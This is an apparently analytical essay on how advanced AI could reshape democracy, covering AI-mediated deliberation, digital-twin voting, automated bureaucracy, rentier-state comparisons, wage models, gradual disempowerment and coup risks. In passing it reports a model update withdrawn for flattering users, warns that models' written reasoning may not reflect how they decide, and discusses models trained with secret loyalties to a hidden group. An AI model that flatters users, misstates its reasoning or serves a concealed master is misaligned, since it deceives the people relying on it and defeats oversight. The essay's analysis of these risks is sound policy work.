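The best evidence on AI and coordination comes from experiments in deliberation, in which people discuss a public question before they decide what they think. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

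1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. If one draft would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins.
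5. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system then uses their criticisms to write and select a revised version.

The simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. A chatbot that merely summarised everyone's views would lack this step.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Participants preferred the AI's statement in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The AI presented the majority's position better than human mediators did, but did not differ significantly from them in how well it included the minority's. Disagreement fell in groups with the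 AI mediator but not in groups without a mediator. The results held in a group selected to match the UK's population.

Since 50% would mean no preference, 56% is a modest advantage. The machine's speed is probably more important, because it took seconds and the human mediators took minutes. Tessler and colleagues report that its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but that its statements after the round of criticism gave the minority too much weight.

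A deeper objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. A discussion of assisted dying seems successful if participants come away understanding much better why they disagree. The machine would still have to look for a statement they could all accept, which might hide the disagreement in vague language.

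Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. If sceptics don't join, the participants no longer represent the public, even if the AI treats everyone who does join fairly.

### Can deliberation reach millions?

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine equal influence, mass participation and careful discussion. A national election gives everyone an equal vote but requires no discussion. A citizens' assembly has equality and discussion but only a few hundred members. Bullock and colleagues hope that AGI could let public bodies consult millions of people meaningfully.

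Some new forms of group coordination already exist without AGI. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform on which software moderates video discussions among 8 to 15 people. It manages the queue of speakers, privately encourages quiet participants to speak and suggests arguments the group has neglected. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, organisers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by video with a human moderator, or use the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, which suggests that deliberations can work without trained moderators. But participants still have to spend several hours deliberating.

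AI may also improve the discussions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,173 Americans, in groups of three, discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned them about their views without arguing for a side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video.

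Li and colleagues scored each discussion on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. Groups with opposing views accounted for most of the improvement.

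The researchers used the same AI model to question participants and to score the discussions, which could have favoured the chatbot groups, although they checked its scores against another model and against human readings of 108 messages. People who used the chatbot tended to change their minds before they met their group, while the others tended to change theirs during the discussion. If this method spread, much of the persuasion in a democracy could happen in private between citizens and one company's software.

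None of these experiments is close to the scale of a national consultation. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) notes that existing systems work in small, tightly controlled settings and would be difficult to scale up. If a consultation drew a million contributions, nobody could read enough of them to tell whether a summary was fair. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes one way to check. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, then asked another 4,500 people to write their own opinion and rate how well an AI summary represented it. They used these ratings to train a model to judge summaries, and its ratings matched people's ratings more closely than those of other AI judges did. A government could ask a random sample of citizens to write and rate in the same way each time it published a summary.

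### Software that votes for you

A more radical way to reach millions is through "digital twins", software that would learn each citizen's views and then comment, negotiate or vote on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues think it seems reasonable to use a twin as a proxy if it accurately represents its owner's interests in 99% of cases.

That would be accurate enough if the errors were random. Suppose 50.4% of voters support a measure and 1% of twins on each side vote the wrong way. The errors almost cancel out, and the measure still passes with 50.39%. But if the twins misrepresent 2% of supporters and no opponents, they are still about 99% accurate overall, yet support falls to 49.4% and the measure fails.

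Early evidence suggests that agents' errors would tend in the same direction. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, scoring 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own leanings were replacing the users' views. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and similar opinions may reflect real agreement among users rather than error.

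Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion this way ever revised one. Most of the others probably never looked, though the low rate could also mean that people were satisfied.

Even a perfect twin would face an objection about dignity, because Bullock and colleagues ask whether people who delegate their political voice give up the chance to take part meaningfully in a shared project. Deliberation is supposed to change people's opinions as well as count them. A man who hears his neighbour describe caring for a disabled son may come to support a benefit he used to oppose, but he won't hear that story if their agents talk instead. Losers also accept a vote more readily when they can see how it was decided, which is much harder if opaque models cast the ballots. These are good reasons to keep elections for humans, but they are weaker objections to an agent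 answering a consultation on bus timetables that its owner would otherwise ignore.

### When submissions outnumber staff

Consider an agency that can handle 10,000 submissions a month and starts to receive 15,000. Its backlog grows by 5,000 a month, so after a year it has 60,000 unread submissions and is six months behind. In general,

months behind = t × (a − c) / c

where t is the number of months, a is the number of submissions that arrive each month and c is the number the agency can handle. If the agency then doubles its capacity to 20,000, it will need another year to clear the backlog. If faster service or better software raises submissions to 20,000 as well, it will never catch up.

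Some public bodies already face this problem. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each researcher to six grant applications a year. It had evidence that AI tools had let some people submit more than 40 in one round. Few researchers were submitting more than six a year, so the limit was mainly a precaution.

AI can make letter campaigns harder for public agencies to handle, even if the number of letters stays the same. Campaigners have long sent form letters, and an agency can group 100,000 copies of the same letter and answer them once. With AI, campaigners can make every letter different. American agencies must respond to the significant points in comments on proposed rules, so a person or software has to check each letter for new significant points.

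An agency can limit submissions per person, as the National Institutes of Health did, if it can tell people apart, for example with the personhood credentials described earlier. But limits are a poor answer when the extra submissions are justified. If AI helps 5,000 more people a month claim benefits they are entitled to, the law is working better, and the agency needs more capacity.

### From caseworkers to systems

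Most agencies will probably turn to automation for that capacity. Researchers use the term "artificial discretion" for AI that takes over some of the judgement officials exercise within the rules. Bullock and colleagues describe three levels. At the lowest level, software produces or simplifies data, for example by extracting a claimant's income from payslips. At the second, it supports a decision by predicting which claims are likely to be wrong. At the highest, it makes the decision itself. The usual advice is to allow this only for clear, simple and repetitive decisions, such as whether an applicant has reached pension age.

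AGI would undermine the technical reason for that advice, since it could also judge complicated cases. Bullock and colleagues imagine a group of agents in which one reads the regulations, another checks earlier court decisions and a third contacts outsiders for missing facts. A human official would then approve or reject the group's recommendation.

Two older theories help to explain how an agency might change. The sociologist Max Weber described the ideal bureaucracy as a hierarchy of trained, full-time officials with defined duties, who follow written rules and keep records. He thought modern administration demanded ever more speed, impartiality and predictability, and that the law was becoming more complex. The political scientist Herbert Simon argued that officials can consider only a few options, forget things and have little time for each decision, so organisations divide work into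 pieces small enough for one person.

An agency could follow Weber and put an AI agent in each existing post, or take Simon's reasoning further and replace the posts with one large system that copies itself as needed. The hierarchy seems safer because one official can catch another's mistakes, but the agents may all be copies of the same model, which would weaken that check. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors, 1 error in 400 gets past both when their misses are independent, compared with 1 in 20 when they have exactly the same blind spots.

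In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a longer-term shift from street-level to screen-level to system-level bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, a caseworker meets the applicant and has real freedom to decide. In a screen-level one, the caseworker fills in a form and the computer largely determines the result. In a system-level one, software decides ordinary cases, and its designers matter most. Robodebt moved far towards the system-level model with very crude software. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to extend that model to work that has so far needed human judgement.

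### The price of speed

Automation's greatest attraction after speed is consistency. Imagine an agency that makes a million decisions a year. If human officials get 3% wrong and software gets 1% wrong, automation prevents 20,000 mistakes a year. The officials' 30,000 mistakes would be spread fairly widely, but the software's 10,000 might all fall on seasonal workers whose income it misreads. Once someone finds that fault, though, the agency can correct it everywhere at once, as Tesla did with rolling stops.

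An AI system may be too opaque for outsiders to see how it reached a decision. Researchers are trying to trace what happens inside AI models, and some models write out their reasoning, but Bullock and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

If officials had to review every decision, the bottleneck would return, as it would for the judge with 10,000 warrant applications. One reviewer could instead check a random sample of 500 decisions a month. If the software gets 1% of cases wrong, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one mistake. But if the software mistreats a group that makes up only 0.1% of applicants, the sample has about a 61% chance of including nobody from that group. Agencies would also need to sample small groups deliberately and take complaints seriously.

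A court can hold an agency liable for its software much as it does for its employees. But replacing an official with software removes the restraint that comes from a personal fear of dismissal or prosecution. A model shared by many agencies could also repeat the same harmful decision across a whole government before any one agency noticed.

Central control is the most serious danger. A government that wants to deny passports to its critics now needs the cooperation of many clerks, some of whom will object, delay or talk to the press. If software made the decisions instead, the government might need only one person with permission to change it. Bullock and colleagues conclude that unless AGI systems include deliberate arrangements for decentralised input, very few people will end up making the decisions, which is incompatible with a free society.

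Better models will not remove this danger, because it does not depend on AI making mistakes. A legislature could require a second institution to approve any change to the system's rules, and give courts a tamper-proof record of every change. This would be easiest before an agency dismisses the staff who could run it without the system.

### Community Notes

An institution can also handle more work by sharing it with the public under fixed rules. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections or context to posts. Bullock and colleagues present it as a successful example of governance that scales, partly because X publishes the algorithm.

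A note appears only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. In a simplified version of the calculation,

share who find the note helpful = q + v × s

where s is +1 for raters on the left and −1 for raters on the right, v measures how much the note appeals to one side, and q is the approval that remains after removing that appeal. The algorithm shows notes with a high q. Suppose 900 raters lean left and 100 lean right. Note A wins over 95% of the left and 5% of the right, and Note B wins over 70% of each. Note A has 860 supporters and Note B has 700, so a simple majority vote would favour A. But A's q is only 0.5 and B's is 0.7, so the algorithm favours B. One side cannot win just by recruiting more raters.

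The same rule can suppress a true correction. If nearly everyone on one side believes a false claim about election fraud, an accurate note will look like Note A and never appear. Waiting for agreement also delays notes, so some people see the post without the correction. To judge whether the system works, we would need to know what share of seriously misleading posts receive a note and how many people see those posts before the note appears. Bullock and colleagues give neither figure, so their claim that the system is "successful" is better supported if it refers to how open the rules are than if it refers to how the notes affect people's beliefs.

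In 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, while people continued to rate them. Software can write far more notes than volunteers, but each note still needs enough human raters from both political sides, so the extra notes could create a backlog like the agency's. Letting AI rate the notes too could clear the backlog, but a note's approval would no longer show that people who disagree about politics had agreed on it.

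## What does the list leave out?

The six variables in Bullock and colleagues' list mostly concern information and administration. They include how much a government can find out, how many cases its offices can handle, and how people organise, keep secrets and prove who they are. None explains why the people who control armies and money would obey voters. One explanation is that rulers need voters to work, fight and pay taxes. If AGI ended that need, citizens could lose their influence over the government even if they kept private messages and efficient courts.

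### Why rulers shared power

In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel reviews research on why democracies arose and why they lasted. He concentrates on countries where rulers extended the vote themselves and leaves revolutions aside. His argument has six steps:

1. People who hold power have no obvious reason to share it, so they must have gained something by extending the vote.
2. They gained soldiers. Wars required mass armies, and it was easier to recruit citizens who had political rights. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars.
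3. They gained money. Wars were expensive, and citizens demanded the vote in return for higher taxes.
4. They gained educated workers, on whom American and British industry depended by the late nineteenth century.
5. Democracies then lasted because they did better than their rivals. They tended to grow richer and win wars, and they handled information better than Soviet planners did.
6. Automation could remove these advantages. Drones could replace soldiers, AI could replace educated workers, and a central government could process the information that overwhelmed the Soviet Union. If automation also widened inequality, the rich would lose more whenever voters chose redistribution. Democracy would then cost the elite a lot and give them little in return.

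The evidence for the early steps is disputed. Von Knebel cites Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to avoid serious unrest. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, reportedly said his reforms were meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a government has to fear, because workers can hold a general strike without guns. Dahlum and colleagues found that industrial workers' campaigns were strongly linked to democratisation.

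This dispute affects what belongs on the list. If rulers shared power because they feared organised citizens, the most important variable is coordination, which is already on the list and which AGI might strengthen. If they shared power because they needed citizens, the list omits the most important variable, which is how much rulers need citizens, and AGI would weaken that need. The two explanations overlap in strikes, which frighten a government largely because it needs the strikers.

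A state's need for its people does not produce democracy on its own, either. The Soviet Union relied on millions of soldiers and educated workers for decades without holding free elections. Democracy also does not end as soon as one need disappears. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both kept universal suffrage. But both still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, so these cases do not show what would happen if the needs for soldiers, workers and taxpayers all disappeared together. Von Knebel accepts that modern democracy is too recent, and has too many possible causes, for firm generalisations.

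### What oil states show

Countries that live off oil offer a rough test, because their governments can raise money without depending on many workers or taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) compares a state that lives off AI with these "rentier states". A government with oil revenue can buy the loyalty of its army and leading families, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how officials spend it. The Gulf monarchies fit this description, giving their citizens generous benefits and little political power. Von Knebel thinks such autocracies could prove the most stable, because the benefits also make them popular.

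Norway is the obvious exception. It was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. Some researchers doubt that oil causes autocracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on natural resources was not associated with a turn to authoritarian rule. They argue that many oil states are autocratic for reasons that predate the oil.

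Norway's institutions survived a huge oil windfall, which is encouraging for established democracies. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes after the oil arrived, so their government still needed them. The oil states are therefore good evidence that a government can do without its citizens' taxes and give them little power, but weaker evidence that an existing democracy would do the same.

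Von Knebel also suggests that oil discourages democracy because it cannot move. Owners who can take their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters who want to tax it. It is unclear whether AI wealth resembles oil in this respect, because a data centre is hard to move but a company can run the same model in another country. If AI wealth moves easily, its owners have less reason to resist democracy, but voters will find it harder to tax.

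### When would wages fall?

Whether workers lose their leverage depends partly on wages, which the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* summarises the conditions under which wages rise or collapse in their model. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task humans can do, and machines eventually do everything up to that limit, wages collapse. They can also collapse earlier if automation spreads faster than companies build the machines and other capital to go with it, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks.

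A simplified model, which is not Korinek and Suh's own, shows how this works. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, machines do a share b of them, and there are K machines for every worker. On any task it can do, a machine does as much as one person. As long as using machines on those tasks is no dearer than using people,

wage = (K × (1 − b) / b)^b

where a wage of 1 is what people would earn without any machines. Workers' share of total income is 1 − b.

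| Share of tasks done by machines | Machines per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 50% | 9 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 90% | 81 | 7.2 | 10% |

With nine machines per worker, automating half the tasks raises wages, but automating 90% of them returns wages to their starting level. If companies build nine times as many machines in the meantime, wages more than double instead. Wages that rise early on therefore may not keep rising.

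The last row matters most for democracy. Workers there are richer than ever but receive only a tenth of the country's income, so a strike would threaten much less of the economy than it does today. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change "relative disempowerment", in which people may live well while losing influence over what the economy produces, a loss that a forecast of living standards alone would not show.

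Full automation may never happen. Dorrell cites the economist Daniel Susskind, who thinks people may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, and may feel morally obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. These preferences would keep some people in work, but a country of well-paid teachers and psychologists could still have a much weaker labour movement than one that depends on its miners and factory workers.

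Sudden unemployment could also harm democracy more directly. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) raises the possibility that displaced workers' insecurity will lead to unrest and that change will come too fast for political institutions. Dorrell notes that just over 30% of German workers were unemployed in 1933, the year Hitler took power. But mass unemployment did not end democracy in Britain or the United States in the 1930s, so other conditions must matter too.

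### Who pays for the state

Taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in the United Kingdom, according to Dorrell. If total wages halved and these taxes fell in proportion, the United States would lose about a third of its revenue and the United Kingdom about 23%. To make up the difference, the United States would have to raise roughly twice as much from its other taxes, just as more people needed government support.

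The obvious replacement is a tax on capital, such as company profits and investment income. Dorrell cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add about 25% to the cost of employing someone but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment. Taxing the two more equally would raise money and slow automation. But when researchers at the International Monetary Fund modelled a 15% tax on capital income in the United Kingdom, they found that households would lose more than twice as much income in total as the tax raised, though many would still be better off.

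Even if the new taxes replaced every lost pound, the government would depend on different people. Suppose five AI companies paid 60% of a country's taxes. A minister would worry far more about one of them leaving than about a protest by a million people who paid almost nothing. The effect on democracy therefore depends on who pays as well as how much the government collects. Spreading ownership of AI companies across the population, for example through a public fund that gave every citizen a share, might preserve some of the government's dependence on its citizens. But this would work only if citizens could vote their shares and the government could not easily take them back.

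### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues combine these losses in a broader theory. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

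Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people will earn a smaller share of the total, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that believed them. AI systems could keep such ideas circulating whatever happened to the believers. The state would also need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

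Each loss makes the others more likely. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying for weaker labour laws and on advertising that makes the change seem natural. Weaker laws then let it replace more workers. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government pays everyone an income because few people have jobs, nobody has to starve, but everyone depends on a government that no longer needs them. All of this could happen even if every AI system did as it was told, because companies and governments that refused to automate would fall behind those that automated.

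Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in this story makes matters worse. In real societies, people who are losing power usually notice and fight back. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose AI costs people 10 points of influence, and each round of knock-on effects is g times the size of the one before. If g is between −1 and 1,

total loss = 10 / (1 − g)

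With a g of 0.5 the total loss is 20 points, and with a g of 0.9 it is 100. At 1 or above, the loss has no limit. But if people's resistance more than offsets the knock-on effects, g is negative, and at −0.5 the total loss is about 7 points.

Nobody knows what g is, and influence has no agreed unit. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the harmful feedbacks exist, but they do not show that the feedbacks are strong enough to run away. They suggest tracking figures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. These figures would help show whether people were losing influence and whether losses in one area preceded losses in another.

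### Soldiers and coups

Replacing soldiers matters even in a country without conscription. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and their families may be in it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limits how badly a government can treat its population. An automated force would remove that limit unless its designers built in a comparable ability to refuse.

This loss may be some way off. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes autonomous military systems as still largely in development, though armed forces already use AI in war. Von Knebel mentions a prediction that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Governments might then have to fear their citizens again, but citizens might also have to fear one another.

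Coups currently need many willing participants. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI could remove this limit by letting a small group do work that used to take thousands of people. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers and officials, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. The plot then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people are involved, that chance rises to about 90%.

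Bullock and colleagues discuss coups as a danger of better coordination, but easier coordination is only part of the problem. Plotters who can coordinate soldiers more easily still have to persuade them, but they would not have to persuade an automated force they controlled. Copies of the same model may also all obey or all refuse, so much depends on how its developers trained it.

Hadshar also discusses secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its official owner. Independent auditors could look for these loyalties, but she notes that audits might weaken another safeguard. A well-meaning company might hide a switch in its models so that it could disable them if the government tried to seize power illegally, and an audit would find that switch too. Hadshar also favours giving courts and the legislature their own access to capable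 AI, which avoids this conflict.

### What people believe

Voters can keep all their formal powers and still lose influence if someone else shapes what they want. The forecasts about deepfakes went wrong partly because it is hard to persuade people who do not already agree. AI may make this easier, at least in conversation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Hackenburg and colleagues from 2025, which suggest that AI can be more persuasive than people. They also describe a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which giving GPT-4 demographic information about the people it was arguing with raised the odds that they would agree with it by over 80%. If 30% of people would otherwise have agreed, an 80% rise in the odds takes that to about 44%.

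People in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part, but a voter can close the chat window. Suppose a canvasser persuades 2 people in every 100 conversations and an AI system persuades 6. If voters are a third as likely to talk to the AI system as to the canvasser, both persuade the same share of the people they approach. The AI system's main advantage would then be that it could approach millions of people at once.

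A campaign's chatbot is probably less dangerous than an assistant that people already trust. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe two ways in which everyday use of AI could affect opinion without anyone planning it:

- If most people draft their arguments with a few similar models, public debate may contain a narrower range of ideas. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved towards the model's view.
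- An assistant that remembers its user and tries to please may harden whatever the user already thinks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

These effects differ, but they could occur together, with people holding their opinions more stubbornly and expressing them in more similar ways. They are also harder to challenge than newspaper bias, because journalists at a rival paper can read a misleading article and reply to it, but nobody else sees a private conversation with an assistant.

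There are reasons not to exaggerate these risks. Decades of research have found that media rarely convert people from one political view to another, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated. An assistant could also reduce polarisation by explaining the other side's arguments in terms its user finds convincing. Whether companies build assistants that do this depends on whether users will pay for one that tells them they might be wrong.

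### Comparing the lists

Two broader surveys help check for further gaps. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divides AI's effects on democracy into four domains: elections and campaigns, citizen deliberation, government services, and social cohesion. It adds that geopolitics and security affect all four. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven "failure modes", including the two effects on opinion and the general loss of citizens' leverage. The other four are floods of submissions to public offices, floods of content that nobody has time to verify, decisions that nobody can audit, and the influence of AI developers' values on governments.

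Most lists leave out governments' dependence on the values of whoever develops their AI models. Few countries can train a frontier model, so most governments will buy one whose developer has already decided which topics it avoids and which opinions it treats as reasonable. A health ministry might use a foreign model to summarise public submissions on assisted dying and receive a summary shaped by the developer's view of which arguments are respectable. The ministry may never notice, because nobody threatened it or refused it anything. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, since a government can adapt them, but it still needs chips to run them and someone with the authority to decide whose values the model should follow.

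The table compares what each list covers. For Carnegie, it counts only the four domains.

| Variable | Bullock and colleagues | von Knebel | Kulveit and colleagues | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' ability to coordinate | Yes | In part | In part | In part | Yes |
| Surveillance and enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Capacity of public bodies | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
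| Privacy tools | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Identity verification | Yes | No | No | In part | No |
| Need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concentration of wealth | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What people believe | No | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Dependence on AI suppliers | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Social cohesion | No | In part | In part | In part | Yes |

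Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on Kulveit and colleagues, and all three accounts that start from power use the same historical research. Still, the need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers is the most serious omission from Bullock and colleagues' list. It meets the selection rule reconstructed earlier, since AGI could by definition do most cognitive work whatever year it arrives, and anyone can track employment taxes as a share of revenue or the number of people in the armed forces. It also affects how to interpret the other variables. For example, easier coordination helps tenants on a rent strike because their landlord needs the money, but it does much less for people whose cooperation nobody needs.

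A legislature can act more easily on Bullock and colleagues' list than on the power-based accounts. It can set rules for identity wallets next year, but it cannot easily decide how much a future government will need its citizens. The list also covers privacy tools and identity checks, which most of the other lists neglect and which may determine whether people can organise while they still have leverage.

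### Would superintelligence make the variables irrelevant?

Some people make a more radical criticism of all these lists, arguing that superintelligence would end the balance of power by default, whoever built it. If the head of a government laboratory had sole control of such a system, it could defeat an army sent by the president to seize the data centres, and nobody could enforce a law the legislature passed to restrain the laboratory head. Democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the system allowed it to. Items such as the cost of checking a tax return would then hardly matter.

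This conclusion assumes, among other things, that a single group gets far enough ahead of its rivals. The best open-weight models recently trailed the leaders by only about three months. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and rivals who had been level with the leader three months earlier might be helpless against it.

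The argument also assumes that the leader could quickly turn intelligence into physical power. A data centre needs electricity, chips and repairs, and a government that moved early could cut these off. The history of nuclear weapons is only mildly encouraging. The United States was the only country that had them from 1945 to 1949, and its democracy survived, but they couldn't be used to read people's messages or replace a disobedient ministry, as AGI might be.

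Finally, the system has to obey its controller. Developers might instead train it to refuse orders that would violate people's rights, under laws that opened its training to public inspection. A legislature would probably struggle to enforce such laws against a secret project. A system that permanently protected today's institutions might also prevent people from improving them. If several groups had comparable systems, or if superintelligence took decades to follow AGI, the separate variables would matter for much longer.

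Carvalho (2025) raises a similar worry without assuming superintelligence. He describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which human-level AGI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break.

Hadshar imagines a quieter version, in which a country like the United States still holds elections, but AI systems from large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates, so that only candidates friendly to those companies get through. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidates compete to offer the most generous payments. The votes are counted honestly and living standards rise, but a small group decides foreign policy, investment and which AI systems the country builds.

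This would be hard to detect with the usual measures of democracy, such as turnout and accurate vote counting. A better test would be whether changing the government still changes policy on matters the powerful care about. The situation might also be hard to reverse, because a single group that dominated the world would have no rivals. Hadshar notes that rival powers defeated Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union.

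Hadshar's scenario depends on AI replacing most or all human work. She says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level. The scenario also assumes that people will fail to stop something almost nobody wants. Hadshar thinks they may notice too late or be unable to coordinate, though she accepts that AI could also help the majority organise faster than ever.

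### Will institutions adapt?

The opposite criticism is that these lists underestimate institutions. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who worry about the distant future have undervalued the ordinary liberal toolkit, and that choosing good institutions may matter more than imagining ideal outcomes. Industrial democracies adapted to factories through social security and collective bargaining. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the approach of advanced AI. Such a break could come before the technology does.

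There are early signs of this. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers struck in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they had demanded. Voters' concern about AI in the November 2026 elections is another sign.

But adaptation takes time, so the objection is much stronger if AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, than if most of the change comes within a few years. Recovery is also far from certain. Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once they had begun to become more autocratic. Economic development made that decline less likely to start but did not help to stop it. Resistance does not always restore democracy either. Jedlička himself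 expects that AI could provoke major social conflict, and some of the people who promise to stop AI may care little about elections.

The most doubtful assumption is that people will still be able to force change in the ways they did before. The screenwriters won because studios could not yet make films without them, and factory workers won because an idle factory cost its owner money every day. A union that bargains now, while employers still need its members, may win a contract or a law that protects them for a time. If it waits until AGI can do its members' jobs, it may be much better organised but unable to put pressure on employers by striking.

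## Which conclusions hold across different futures?

Courts, legislatures and public agencies must decide when to act even though nobody can give them reliable odds on when AGI will arrive. They can still compare plans by asking how each would do in several very different futures.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

In scenario planning, people describe several plausible futures in detail, without giving odds, and ask what they would need in each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published such scenarios in 2026 for AI's progress to 2030. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, explains that OECD researchers built them by analysing trends, looking for early signs of change, mapping the forces that drive progress and setting out the technical steps that might come next. The researchers also projected, only as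 an illustration, how long AI systems could keep working at a given success rate in fields such as software engineering and robotics.

The OECD set out scenarios in which AI progress plateaus, slows, continues or speeds up. It gave them no probabilities and found too little evidence to rule any out.

Scenarios alone are not enough for a government to choose a plan. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a method for choosing one, called robust decision making. Planners use a computer to test a plan against hundreds or thousands of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then change the plan and test it again. When RAND researchers tested a southern Californian water agency's long-term plan, it did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The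 agency could prepare for that combination without agreeing on how likely it was.

One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a small-claims court is deciding whether to hire more judges. The costs below are invented and include the harm that delays do to people who sue.

| Plan | Cost if claims stay level | Cost if claims surge | Largest regret |
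|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nobody | $0 | $100 million | $70 million |
| Hire 20 judges now | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Train 20 reserve judges and call them up if needed | $8 million | $40 million | $10 million |

The reserve always costs a little more than the cheapest plan. A court that is sure claims will surge should hire now, but one that has no idea whether they will would probably prefer the reserve.

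The reserve is also a simple adaptive pathway, an approach that Dutch researchers developed for water management. Planners take a first step now, decide what they might do later, and choose a trigger for changing course. The trigger has to come early enough for the next step to take effect:

trigger = capacity − yearly increase × years needed to respond

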